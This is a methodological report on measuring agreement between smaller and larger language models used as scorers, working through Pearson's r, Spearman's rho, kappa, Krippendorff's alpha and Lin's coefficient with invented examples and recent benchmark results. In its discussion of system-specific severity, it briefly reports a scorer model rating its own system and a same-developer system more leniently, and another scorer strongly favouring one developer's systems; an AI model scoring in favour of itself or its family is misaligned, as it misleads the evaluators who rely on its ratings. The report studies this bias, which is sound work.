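# Agreement between small and large language models as scorers: how to read Pearson, Spearman and Krippendorff's alpha

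## Two models rate the same outputs: how the coefficients are calculated

A language model can score another language model's outputs. An evaluator writes a prompt saying what to look for, such as the coherence of a summary or the harmfulness of a reply, attaches the output, and asks for a number on a fixed scale. This report calls a model used this way a *scorer*, though much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge". The evaluator then treats the scores as measurements, averaging them, ranking systems by them, or picking out the worst-rated outputs to review.

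Every rating costs a call to a model, and the calls add up. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, evaluated over a million model responses to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code turns harmful on unrelated questions. On their main benchmark each model under test produced 720 sentence completions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the cheap end of Anthropic's range, rated every one from 0 to 10. At that volume the choice between a cheap scorer and an expensive one can decide whether a study happens at all. Hence the usual bargain: the smaller model does the scoring, and the evaluator offers some evidence that a larger model would have given much the same ratings. ("Smaller" and "larger" refer to the number of parameters where the developer has published it, and to the price tier where not.)

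The evidence comes from a validation sample, a modest number of outputs that both models rate using the same prompt and scale. This gives the evaluator two columns of numbers. *SLMJury* (2026) uses this design in one experiment. Small models rate responses to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, from 1 to 5, and two large models, GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (397 billion), rate the same responses. In another experiment, the same small models rate 1,600 summaries that people have also rated, which tests agreement with humans instead. Published validation samples do not always pair a small model with a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4.1-mini rate 100 of the completions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated, and both are small-tier models.

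Klaus Krippendorff devised the alpha coefficient for people coding texts, but his conditions for such a sample apply to models with little change. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he says the coders must work independently, from identical written instructions and nothing else, and the sample must be large enough to represent the diversity of the material. That last condition is easy to neglect with model outputs. If one reply in five hundred is dangerous, a random sample of a hundred will probably contain none, and the scores won't show how either model rates a dangerous reply.

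Krippendorff also distinguishes three meanings of "reliable". Stability is one coder giving the same answer twice, replicability is different coders giving the same answer, and accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. In Schreiber and Goldstein's check, Claude Haiku 4.5 was very stable, with 94% identical scores across repeated runs, but its replicability against GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate. Comparing a smaller model with a larger one measures replicability, and it measures accuracy only if there is a separate reason to trust the larger model's ratings.

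Some studies screen their scorers first, so there is no need to calculate coefficients for those that fail. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) required each model to return scores that a program could read, with at most 10% failures on the first attempt. It also required that the model never rate the bad item higher when given pairs of one good and one bad item.

### Ten outputs

The numbers below are invented, and small enough to check by hand. Two models have rated the same ten outputs from 1 to 10.

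| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Smaller model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both columns have a mean of 5.5. The models' scores match only on the fifth and sixth outputs. The larger model's scores range from one end of the scale to the other, while the smaller model's scores stay between 4 and 7.

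### Pearson's r and Spearman's rho

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of ratings follow a straight line. Write x for the larger model's ratings, y for the smaller model's, and x̄ and ȳ for the two means. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

To get the numerator of Pearson's r, we subtract each scorer's mean from its ratings, multiply the two differences for each output, and add up the products, which gives 40.5. Dividing by the denominator adjusts for how widely each scorer spreads its ratings and keeps r between −1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 118.5 for the larger model and 14.5 for the smaller, so the denominator is √(118.5 × 14.5) = 41.45, and r = 40.5 / 41.45 = 0.977.

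Pearson's coefficient is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line's steepness and height don't matter, because the formula subtracts each scorer's mean and divides by each scorer's spread.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. The evaluator ranks each model's ten ratings separately, from lowest (1) to highest (10), and gives tied ratings the average of the places they occupy. The larger model's two 1s occupy places 1 and 2, so each gets rank 1.5. The smaller model's three 4s occupy places 1 to 3, so each gets rank 2. For these ranks, the formula's numerator is 77.5 and its denominator is √(81.5 × 77.5), which gives rho = 0.975.

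Many textbooks give a shortcut for rho, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. It is exact only if no ratings tie. For the ten outputs it gives 0.976, and the error is trivial. With hundreds of outputs on a five-point scale, nearly every output shares its rating with another, so the evaluator should use the full formula.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists r, rho and Cohen's kappa as the measures that researchers commonly use in this field. Kappa is for categories:

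κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of outputs that both scorers put in the same category, and pₑ is the share that would match by luck if each scorer handed out categories at random in its own usual proportions. To apply it to ratings, *SLMJury* first cuts the five-point scale in two, with scores of 4 and 5 on one side, and so its kappa concerns only whether both models land on the same side of the cut.

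### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two ratings of the same output. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection, regardless of which output they belong to or who gave them. If the scorers always match, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If Dₒ equals Dₑ, alpha is 0, and if Dₒ is larger than Dₑ, alpha is negative.

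*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) illustrates the role of Dₑ with a worked example. Two people, Meg and Owen, each answer 0 or 1 for ten items, and they match on six of them. Fourteen of their twenty answers are 0, so many matches would occur by chance. Two answers drawn at random from the twenty differ 44% of the time (Dₑ), and Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time. Their 60% agreement is therefore barely better than chance, and alpha is only 0.095.

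For numerical ratings, the evaluator also has to choose a distance. *Interval* alpha uses the squared difference between the scores, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. According to the documentation of the R package *krippendorffsalpha*, Krippendorff recommends this version for interval data, where a step of one point means the same anywhere on the scale.

The two models' ratings of the ten outputs differ by 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3 points. The squares of these differences add up to 52, so Dₒ = 52 / 10 = 5.2. Dₑ is calculated from all twenty ratings pooled together. They form 190 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 2,660, so Dₑ = 2,660 / 190 = 14.0. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 5.2 / 14.0 = 0.629.

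Pearson's r is 0.977 and interval alpha is 0.629 on the same twenty numbers. Both are correct, and the later argument for absolute agreement depends on why they differ.

*Ordinal* alpha treats the scores as ranks. It assumes that 8 is better than 6 and makes no assumption about how much better. The distance between two scores depends on how many ratings in the pool lie between them. In Krippendorff's formula, with n_g for the number of times that score g occurs in the pool, the squared distance between scores c and k is

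δ² = ( Σ n_g from c to k − (n_c + n_k) / 2 )²

The larger model rates the first output 1 and the smaller model rates it 4. The pool contains two 1s, one 2, one 3 and three 4s, which makes seven ratings from 1 to 4. Subtracting half of the 1s and half of the 4s, 2.5 in total, gives a distance of 4.5, or 20.25 when squared. The distance equals the difference between the two ratings' ranks when all twenty ratings are ranked together, with tied ratings sharing an average rank as before. A 1 has a pooled rank of 1.5 and a 4 has a pooled rank of 6, so the difference is again 4.5.

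### One pool or two lists

Rho and ordinal alpha both use ranks, but rho ranks each scorer's ratings separately and ordinal alpha ranks all twenty ratings together. In each cell of the table, the larger model's figure comes first.

| Output | Ratings | Ranks in separate lists (rho) | Ranks in one pool (ordinal alpha) | Squared difference of pooled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 6 | 20.25 |
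| 2 | 1, 4 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 6 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 2 | 3, 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 4.5 | 4, 9 | 25 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 4.5 | 9, 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6.5 | 12, 12 | 0 |
| 7 | 8, 6 | 7, 6.5 | 17, 12 | 25 |
| 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 9 | 18, 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 7 | 9.5, 9 | 19.5, 15 | 20.25 |
| 10 | 10, 7 | 9.5, 9 | 19.5, 15 | 20.25 |

An output's two ranks differ by at most one place in the separate lists and by up to five in the pool. The last column adds up to 149, so Dₒ = 14.9. The same calculation over all 190 pairs gives Dₑ = 69.05, so ordinal alpha is 1 − 14.9 / 69.05 = 0.784.

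Now suppose the smaller model had given every output three more points, so that its ratings were 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10. Its ranking of the outputs would not change, and rho would stay at 0.975 and r at 0.977. Like rho, ordinal alpha is based on ranks, but it responds to a difference in level because it ranks both models' ratings together. Most of the smaller model's ratings would now rank above most of the larger model's, and ordinal alpha would fall from 0.784 to 0.585. Interval alpha would fall much further, to 0.242.

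If two observers each rank N outputs, using the numbers 1 to N exactly once, ordinal alpha equals Spearman's rho, up to a small correction for sample size. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that with two observers the coefficients are identical provided no ranks tie. This can mislead when scorers give ratings, because two scorers need not use the same numbers. Suppose one model gives five outputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another gives the same five 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. Neither list contains a tie and rho is 1, but ordinal alpha is −0.364.

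Alpha can also be higher than rho. On Schreiber and Goldstein's 100 completions, alpha between the two small-tier models was 0.63, rho was 0.60 and kappa was 0.65. The coefficients differ widely in the ten-output example because of the ratings chosen for it, and with other ratings they can be nearly equal.

### Which distance the studies use

The label "Krippendorff's alpha" in a results table is therefore incomplete unless it also names the distance used. Besides the interval and ordinal distances, alpha can use a *nominal* distance, which treats any two different scores as equally far apart, so an 8 against a 6 counts as much as a 10 against a 1 would. Nominal alpha for the ten outputs is 0.136, because only two of the ten pairs of scores match exactly.

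Recent studies of language models as scorers have used all three distances. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* uses interval distance for scores from 1 to 5. *Agreement Without Alignment* uses ordinal distance for its three-point and five-point scales and nominal distance for yes-or-no questions. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares pairs of scorers on the emails both have rated, using nominal distance throughout. Its scorers range from Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, to Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Its alphas are not directly comparable with those in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, because the two studies use different distances in the same formula.

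How much the choice of distance affects alpha depends on the data. In an example of Krippendorff's with four human observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. In one from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles towards a political challenger on a scale from 0 to 3, and the three values were 0.477, 0.760 and 0.757. Nominal alpha is the lowest in both examples, while ordinal and interval alpha are close together and neither is consistently higher. Hayes and Krippendorff explain that nominal alpha is lower when people disagree mostly by a single step, because nominal distance gives no credit for near misses.

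Using interval distance in Krippendorff's alpha assumes that the step from 2 to 3 on a language model's rating scale is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. A prompt that only asks for a number from 1 to 10 gives little reason to believe this, so ordinal distance is the more cautious choice. But an evaluator who averages the ratings is also treating the steps as equal, and interval alpha fits that use.

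### What "normalised" means

Evaluators often report that they normalised the ratings before comparing them, which usually means they mapped the scale onto the range from 0 to 1. For a scale from 1 to 10, the formula is (score − 1) / 9, which turns a 1 into 0, a 4 into 0.33, a 7 into 0.67 and a 10 into 1. This is a convenience that lets evaluators plot ratings from five-point and ten-point scales on the same axis, and lets readers interpret 0.67 without knowing the original scale.

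This is a *common rescaling*, in which both scorers' ratings go through one formula. In a *separate rescaling*, the evaluator adjusts each scorer's ratings by that scorer's own mean and spread, or maps each scorer's own lowest and highest ratings to 0 and 1. In the ten-output example, the second method would turn the smaller model's 4s into 0 and its 7s into 1, while a common rescaling would give 0.33 and 0.67. A paper that mentions only "normalised scores" could mean either common or separate rescaling. A common rescaling of this kind changes none of the four coefficients. Krippendorff notes, for example, that dividing all interval differences by the range of the data does not affect alpha. The effects of separate rescaling need their own section.

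### The thresholds 0.667 and 0.800

The two thresholds nearly everyone uses to judge whether an alpha is high enough, 0.667 and 0.800, come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. According to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, the 2019 edition advises researchers to aim for 1.000, even if only as an ideal, to reject data with an alpha below 0.667, and in most cases to treat data as reliable from 0.800. Social scientists customarily draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between the two thresholds.

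The thresholds concern what the data may be used for, and they depend on the stakes. The manual says the analyst should use a stricter criterion if a result could endanger someone's life. Hayes and Krippendorff likewise base the required minimum on the research problem, and they compare it with the uncertainty of alpha as well as its value. For the 40 newspaper articles, ordinal alpha was 0.760, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.708 to 0.808. By repeatedly resampling the data, they estimated a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.800 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.700. The ratings are therefore reliable enough for a study that requires 0.700 but not for one that requires 0.800. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, also recommends reporting confidence intervals. Chance can considerably affect alpha in a validation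 sample of 100 outputs, and the value alone doesn't show how much.

Papers that cite Krippendorff's thresholds tend to describe them more leniently than he did. *Beyond Recall* (2026), which measures agreement among language models from several providers, describes 0.667 as the mark of "substantial reliability", whereas Krippendorff recommends discarding data that fall below it. A very small difference in alpha can decide whether a panel meets the threshold. When ordinal alpha was recalculated with a standard software package, the study's panel of five scorers reached 0.668, only 0.001 above the threshold. For a panel of seven, the study's own calculation gave 0.535 and the package gave 0.579 from the same ratings. A report that compares alpha with a threshold should therefore name the distance function, the software and how the software treats missing ratings.

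In the ten-output example, the interval alpha of 0.629 is below 0.667, so an evaluator who follows Krippendorff would not use the two models interchangeably. The ordinal alpha of 0.784 is high enough for tentative conclusions. These thresholds do not apply to r and rho, because Krippendorff set them for a coefficient that reaches 1 only when the scores are the same. An r of 0.977 therefore cannot be judged against the 0.800 threshold.

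## The case for correlation: a smaller model need only keep the order

Evaluators often use scores only to compare *systems*, meaning whatever produced the outputs. They want to know whether a new version of a model answers better than the old one, or whether a training method made a model more harmful than a control did. A scorer can be a point and a half too strict without affecting such a comparison, as long as it is equally strict with both systems. On this view, the interval alpha of 0.629 in the ten-output example does not indicate a real problem. Alpha counts severity and compression as disagreement, but neither need change which system scores higher.

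Suppose the smaller model's score for every output is a + b × the larger model's score, with b positive. Then each system's average score from the smaller model is also a + b × its average from the larger model. When we subtract one system's average from another's, a cancels, so the gap between them is b times the gap under the larger model. Because b is positive, the same system is ahead.

Say that system A produced the first five of the ten outputs and system B the last five. The larger model's averages are 2.4 for A and 8.6 for B, and the smaller model's are 4.4 and 6.6. The gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.2, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. It isn't one, because the smaller model's ratings also vary less within each system. Measured in standard deviations within systems, the gap is 3.7 for the larger model and 4.0 for the smaller, so a significance test would pick out B at least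 as easily from the smaller model's ratings. (Fixed thresholds, such as "flag everything below 3", are another matter.)

### Which changes leave r and rho alone

Pearson's r stays the same under any positive linear change in one scorer's ratings, because its formula removes each scorer's mean and spread. For example, replacing each of the smaller model's ratings y with 3y − 11 would stretch their range from 4-to-7 to the full 1-to-10 scale, and r would still be 0.977.

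Spearman's rho stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, linear or curved, because the ranks don't change. For example, raising two to the power of each of the smaller model's ratings turns 4, 5, 6 and 7 into 16, 32, 64 and 128. The relation to the larger model's ratings is then curved and Pearson's r falls to 0.943, but rho stays at 0.975.

The word "strictly" matters because ties lower rho. If the smaller model gave a 7 to every output that it now rates 5 or higher, no two outputs would swap places, but seven of the ten would tie and rho would fall to 0.803. No later correction to the scores could recover the order of the tied outputs. Real scorers also bunch their scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, that four models gave to solutions of research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale,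 while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, put most of their scores near 10.

Two scorers can also put every output in the same order and still disagree about which system has the higher average. Suppose the larger model gives system A's two outputs 5 and 5, and system B's two outputs 1 and 8. The smaller model gives them 3 and 3, and 1 and 8. Both models put the four outputs in the same order, so rho is exactly 1, and r is 0.92. But the larger model's averages favour A, 5 to 4.5, while the smaller model's favour B, 4.5 to 3. The order of averages is guaranteed to stay the same only if the smaller model's scores are an increasing linear function of the larger model's.

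*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows more generally that making errors at the same rates for every system is enough for a scorer to recover the true ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. With pass-or-fail scores, the average is the pass rate, and a scorer with constant error rates changes it linearly. With three levels, the scorer can misplace the middle one, as the smaller model did with the 5s.

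### Why averages agree better than single outputs

An evaluator who ranks systems can compute the correlation across systems. *OpinSummEval* (2023) defines this *system-level correlation* in the usual way, as the correlation between one scorer's average score for each system and the other scorer's. It is normally higher than the correlation across single outputs, sometimes much higher.

To see why, suppose that two scorers see the same differences between systems, with variance τ² from system to system, and that each adds its own independent error with variance σ² to every output. For simplicity, treat the rest of the variation within a system as error. The correlation between single outputs is then τ² / (τ² + σ²). Averaging n outputs per system divides the error variance by n, so the correlation between averages is

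τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the correlation is 0.20 for single outputs, 0.86 for averages of 25 and 0.96 for averages of 100. Two scorers that look almost unrelated on single outputs can therefore rank systems in nearly the same order when their scores are averaged over many outputs. Single-output correlations between language models as scorers are usually higher than 0.20. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the mean r between pairs of 13 scorers was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third.

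All of this depends on the errors being independent. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the variance of an average score difference between two systems as the variance for a single input divided by the number of inputs, and notes that the estimate is still biased. If the difference on a single input has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.2 after 100 inputs and 0.02 after 10,000. A scorer that favours one system by 0.3 points has the same bias at both sample sizes, so the larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

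Still, a biased scorer can be worth using if it is less noisy. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared automatic metrics with human raters, whom they treat as unbiased but noisy. In machine translation, the metrics were better than the human raters at identifying the stronger of two systems when there were few human judgments or when the systems were close in quality.

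### Three recent benchmarks

The most direct evidence about small scorers comes from *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists. GPT-OSS-120B and three smaller Qwen 3.5 models scored the same 9,045 answers. Code first pairs each item in an answer with an item in the reference list, and the scorer marks each pair correct or incorrect. From these marks, a formula combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of reference items found into an F1 score from 0 to 1. The table compares each smaller model with GPT-OSS-120B, which gave a mean score of 0.346.

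| Smaller model | Mean score | Mean absolute difference | Mean signed difference (GPT-OSS-120B minus smaller) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.362 | 0.022 | −0.015 | 0.973 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.345 | 0.024 | +0.002 | 0.966 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.354 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.972 |

So a model with 4 billion parameters ordered the answers almost exactly as one with 120 billion did. The scorer only had to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing, and I don't expect the result to carry over fully to a vague request such as "rate the helpfulness from 1 to 10".

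The rho values are also high partly because of ties. Every scorer gave between 37.8% and 39.7% of the answers a zero. If two scorers agreed exactly on which 39% deserved zero and ordered the rest at random, rho would already be about 0.76. If the zeros coincide, a rho of 0.97 implies a correlation of roughly 0.87 on the remaining answers, which is good agreement but weaker than 0.97 suggests.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 9,045 answers, so the experiment did not test whether the smaller models would rank systems as GPT-OSS-120B does. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the rankings would be nearly identical, which is plausible but goes beyond their data. The same scorer also has to rate every system. On their leaderboard, which uses GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.350 and Opus 4.6 scores 0.346. Qwen 3.5 27B gives Opus 4.6 0.362, and using that score instead would put the older model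 ahead.

Two other benchmarks test rankings of systems, but they compare large models with one another. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent. Three scorers, gpt-5.6-sol, qwen3.8-max and grok-4.5, rated all 1,602 runs from 0 to 10. Their mean scores were 5.37, 6.38 and 6.24, a difference of up to about one point. The mean pairwise rho was 0.83 over single runs. For the rankings of the nine models, Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.955. With three scorers, that corresponds to a mean pairwise rho of 0.93, which is higher than 0.83 because each model's scores are averaged over its runs.

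*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with pass-or-fail items. Its scorers check military planning briefs against lists of expert requirements, and a weighted formula turns the verdicts into a score, with 1 for a perfect brief. On 216 briefs from ten models, the main scorer, gpt-5.6, gave the same verdict as Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85% of items and as Claude Opus 5 on 80%. When each scorer's results were averaged by model, gpt-5.6's ten averages had a rho of 0.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 0.94 with Claude Opus 5's. Both alternate scorers gave higher scores than gpt-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.04 on average and Claude Opus 5 by 0.09, which the paper describes as a "roughly constant offset".

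### Correlation that comes from the gaps between systems

A validation sample usually pools outputs from several systems, so the correlation reflects both whether the scorers agree about which systems are better and whether they agree about which of one system's outputs are better. Scorers can agree strongly about the systems without agreeing at all about the outputs within each system.

If we reassign the smaller model's ratings of the ten outputs within each system, so that A's outputs get 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and B's get 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, the averages are still 4.4 and 6.6. Within each system, the smaller model now tends to give higher ratings to the outputs that the larger model rates lowest, and r is −0.76. Pooled over all ten outputs, r is still +0.69.

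Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on real data, with prompts in place of systems and reference labels in place of a second scorer. GPT-5 rated four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Given those shares, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Using GPT-5's scores to choose which response to keep gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

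A defender of correlation can accept all of this and reply that agreement within prompts is needed to pick the best response to a prompt but not to rank systems. Landesberg allows that pooled measures can be suitable for benchmarking models across many prompts. The reply is sound, but it means a pooled r is the wrong statistic for either job. An evaluator who ranks systems should report the correlation between the systems' averages, and one who selects or flags single outputs should report the correlation within groups.

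The same problem arises when scorers rank whole systems, because a few very weak systems make any ranking easy to reproduce. In K-Bench the system averages run from 2.78 to 8.04, and all three scorers put the same four models in the bottom four places, in the same order. Rho between gpt-5.6-sol and either of the other scorers is 0.90 over all nine models, but about 0.4 over the top five. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found the same effect when comparing the word-overlap metric ROUGE with human judgments. The correlation was near 0 among pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts that researchers commonly report. A high correlation across systems of mixed quality is therefore weak evidence that two scorers will agree on which of two good systems is better.

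### Severity that varies from system to system

An offset cancels only if it is the same for every system. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) criticises validating scorers on single outputs because this ignores which system produced each output, and so overlooks a scorer's bias towards particular systems. K-Bench's tables show such a bias. The table compares the average score that gpt-5.6-sol, the strict scorer, gave each system with the average from the other two scorers.

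| System | Other two scorers | gpt-5.6-sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 8.22 | 6.40 | −1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 8.11 | 7.90 | −0.21 |
| kimi-k3 | 7.68 | 6.15 | −1.53 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 7.60 | 7.17 | −0.43 |
| grok-4.5 | 7.36 | 6.15 | −1.21 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 6.36 | 4.80 | −1.56 |
| muse-spark-1.2 | 4.53 | 3.76 | −0.77 |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 3.98 | 3.61 | −0.37 |
| nemotron-3-ultra-550b-a55b | 2.97 | 2.42 | −0.55 |

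Some of the variation doesn't affect the order of the systems. A system that averages 3 has few points to lose, so a strict scorer deducts less from it. But kimi-k3 and gpt-5.6-luna score within 0.1 of each other under the other two scorers, and gpt-5.6-sol deducted 1.53 points from kimi-k3 and 0.43 from gpt-5.6-luna. No single rule for converting one scorer's scale into the other's would produce such different deductions for two systems with nearly equal scores.

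A Kendall's W of 0.955 still left open which system came first. The other two scorers put claude-opus-5 ahead of gpt-5.6-sol by 0.11. When gpt-5.6-sol was the scorer, its offsets for the two systems differed by 1.61 in its own favor, so it came first by 1.50. Brueckner and colleagues had removed the models' names from everything the scorers saw. They could not determine whether the advantage gpt-5.6-sol gave gpt-5.6-luna, which comes from the same developer, was family preference or a real difference of judgment.

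The offsets in MA-Bench vary too, though far less. Across all twenty systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score minus gpt-5.6's ranges from −0.020 to +0.083. The largest offset is for Qwen3.8-Max, which ranks twelfth under gpt-5.6 and eighth under Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark 1.3 is first under both. The confidence intervals are about ±0.08, so the benchmark could not separate most of the systems that changed places, and "roughly constant" is a fair description of the offsets for ranking the top systems against the bottom ones.

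*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives a less reassuring result. Five scorers picked the better of two responses in 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, and the study compared their rankings of the systems with one from human votes. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two low-cost models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each reached 0.89, which means they put 34 of the 36 pairs in the human order. GPT-6 Luna, also low-cost, strongly favoured Anthropic's systems and reached 0.17, or 21 of 36 pairs.

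Averaging more verdicts helped only where the bias was small. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a small bias, agreed only weakly with individual human votes (kappa 0.27) but reproduced the human ranking almost perfectly. Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each scorer needed to reliably reproduce the human preference on 23 pairs of systems where that preference was clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna, which had a large bias, failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100.

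An evaluator who wants to rely on order alone should therefore check each system's offset, which is the average difference between the smaller and the larger model's scores for that system. Two systems change places when their offsets differ by more than the gap between their average scores, in the direction that favours the lower-scoring system. This check needs more data than a correlation does. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from output to output, a validation sample of 100 outputs from nine systems, about eleven each, gives offsets that are uncertain by almost 0.9 points either way. With 100 outputs per system, the uncertainty falls to 0.3.

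## The case for absolute agreement: the same output should get the same score

Many evaluations compare a score with a fixed number. A developer may release a model only if its answers average at least 7. A safety report may give the percentage of replies that scored 8 or higher for harmfulness, and a monitoring system may alert a person whenever a reply scores 3 or lower. A scorer can put every output in the right order and still get all three results wrong. In the ten-output example, rho is 0.975, yet an alarm set at 3 would go off for four outputs with the larger model and none with the smaller one. On this view, a smaller model can replace a larger one only if it gives each output the same or almost the same score.

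Psychologists have long distinguished agreement from reliability. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, use "agreement" for judges who assign exactly the same values and "reliability" for judges whose ratings are proportional once each judge's mean is subtracted. Krippendorff uses "reliability" more broadly. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applies Tinsley and Weiss's distinction to people rating photographs. A researcher who wants the most and least attractive faces in a set needs raters who order the faces consistently, while one who wants every face above a preset score needs raters who agree on the scores.

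Tinsley and Weiss add a case that is common in language model evaluation. If different judges rate different subjects, any difference in the judges' severity will appear as a difference between the subjects. This happens when a smaller model rates most outputs and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. It is also why the same scorer has to rate every system on the ListQA leaderboard. Neither of these cases involves a fixed threshold.

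### How severity and compression lower alpha

For two scorers, a short formula separates the effects of severity, compression and correlation on interval alpha. Write sx and sy for the standard deviations of the two scorers' ratings, with variances that divide by n, and d for the difference between their means. The observed disagreement is

Dₒ = sx² + sy² − 2·r·sx·sy + d²

The expected disagreement is twice the variance of the pooled ratings. That variance is the average of sx² and sy², plus d²/4, because each scorer's mean lies d/2 away from the mean of the pool. So

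Dₑ = sx² + sy² + d²/2

Putting both into α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ gives

α = (2·r·sx·sy − d²/2) / (sx² + sy² + d²/2)

This holds for large samples. In a small sample, Dₑ is slightly larger because a rating is never paired with itself. For n outputs, the exact value is the one above multiplied by 2n/(2n − 1), which is 20/19 when n is 10 and 200/199 when n is 100.

If r is 1 and both scorers spread their ratings equally widely, but one is more lenient by one standard deviation, alpha is (2 − 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.60. With an offset of two standard deviations, alpha is 0, as it would be for random scoring, even though either scorer's ratings would predict the other's perfectly. An offset of two thirds of a standard deviation lowers alpha to Krippendorff's 0.800 threshold, and an offset of 0.89 standard deviations lowers it to his 0.667 threshold.

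Compression has a milder effect. If the means are equal and r is still 1, alpha is 0.80 when one scorer's spread is half the other's, and 0.60 when it is a third.

The ten-output example is close to that last case. The standard deviations are 3.44 and 1.20, a ratio of 0.35, and the means are equal, so d is 0. The formula gives 8.1 / 13.3 = 0.609, and the small-sample correction raises this to the 0.629 calculated earlier. If r were exactly 1, the formula would give 0.623. Compression therefore accounts for almost all of the gap between alpha and 1, and imperfect correlation accounts for about 0.014.

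How much of this matters depends on what the evaluator reports. If they publish only the average score, they need d to be small, and in the ten-output example both models' scores average 5.5. If they publish the share of outputs rated 8 or higher, the same example gives 40% with the larger model and 0% with the smaller. If they act on individual scores, they need similar means, similar spreads and a high correlation, and alpha is high only when all three hold.

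### Lin's coefficient and the intraclass correlation

Other fields have their own coefficients for absolute agreement. Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, measures how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two readings are equal. Pearson's r measures closeness to whichever straight line fits best. In the notation above, Lin's coefficient is

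ρc = 2·r·sx·sy / (sx² + sy² + d²)

VSNi, which publishes the statistics program Genstat, writes the same coefficient as r multiplied by a correction factor that depends only on the ratio of the spreads and the difference in means. For the ten outputs, the factor is 0.623 and the coefficient is 0.977 × 0.623 = 0.609. The manual for MedCalc, another statistics program, calls r the precision and the correction factor the accuracy. It also cites a scale that rates agreement between continuous measurements as "poor" below 0.90, which is a stricter standard than Krippendorff's.

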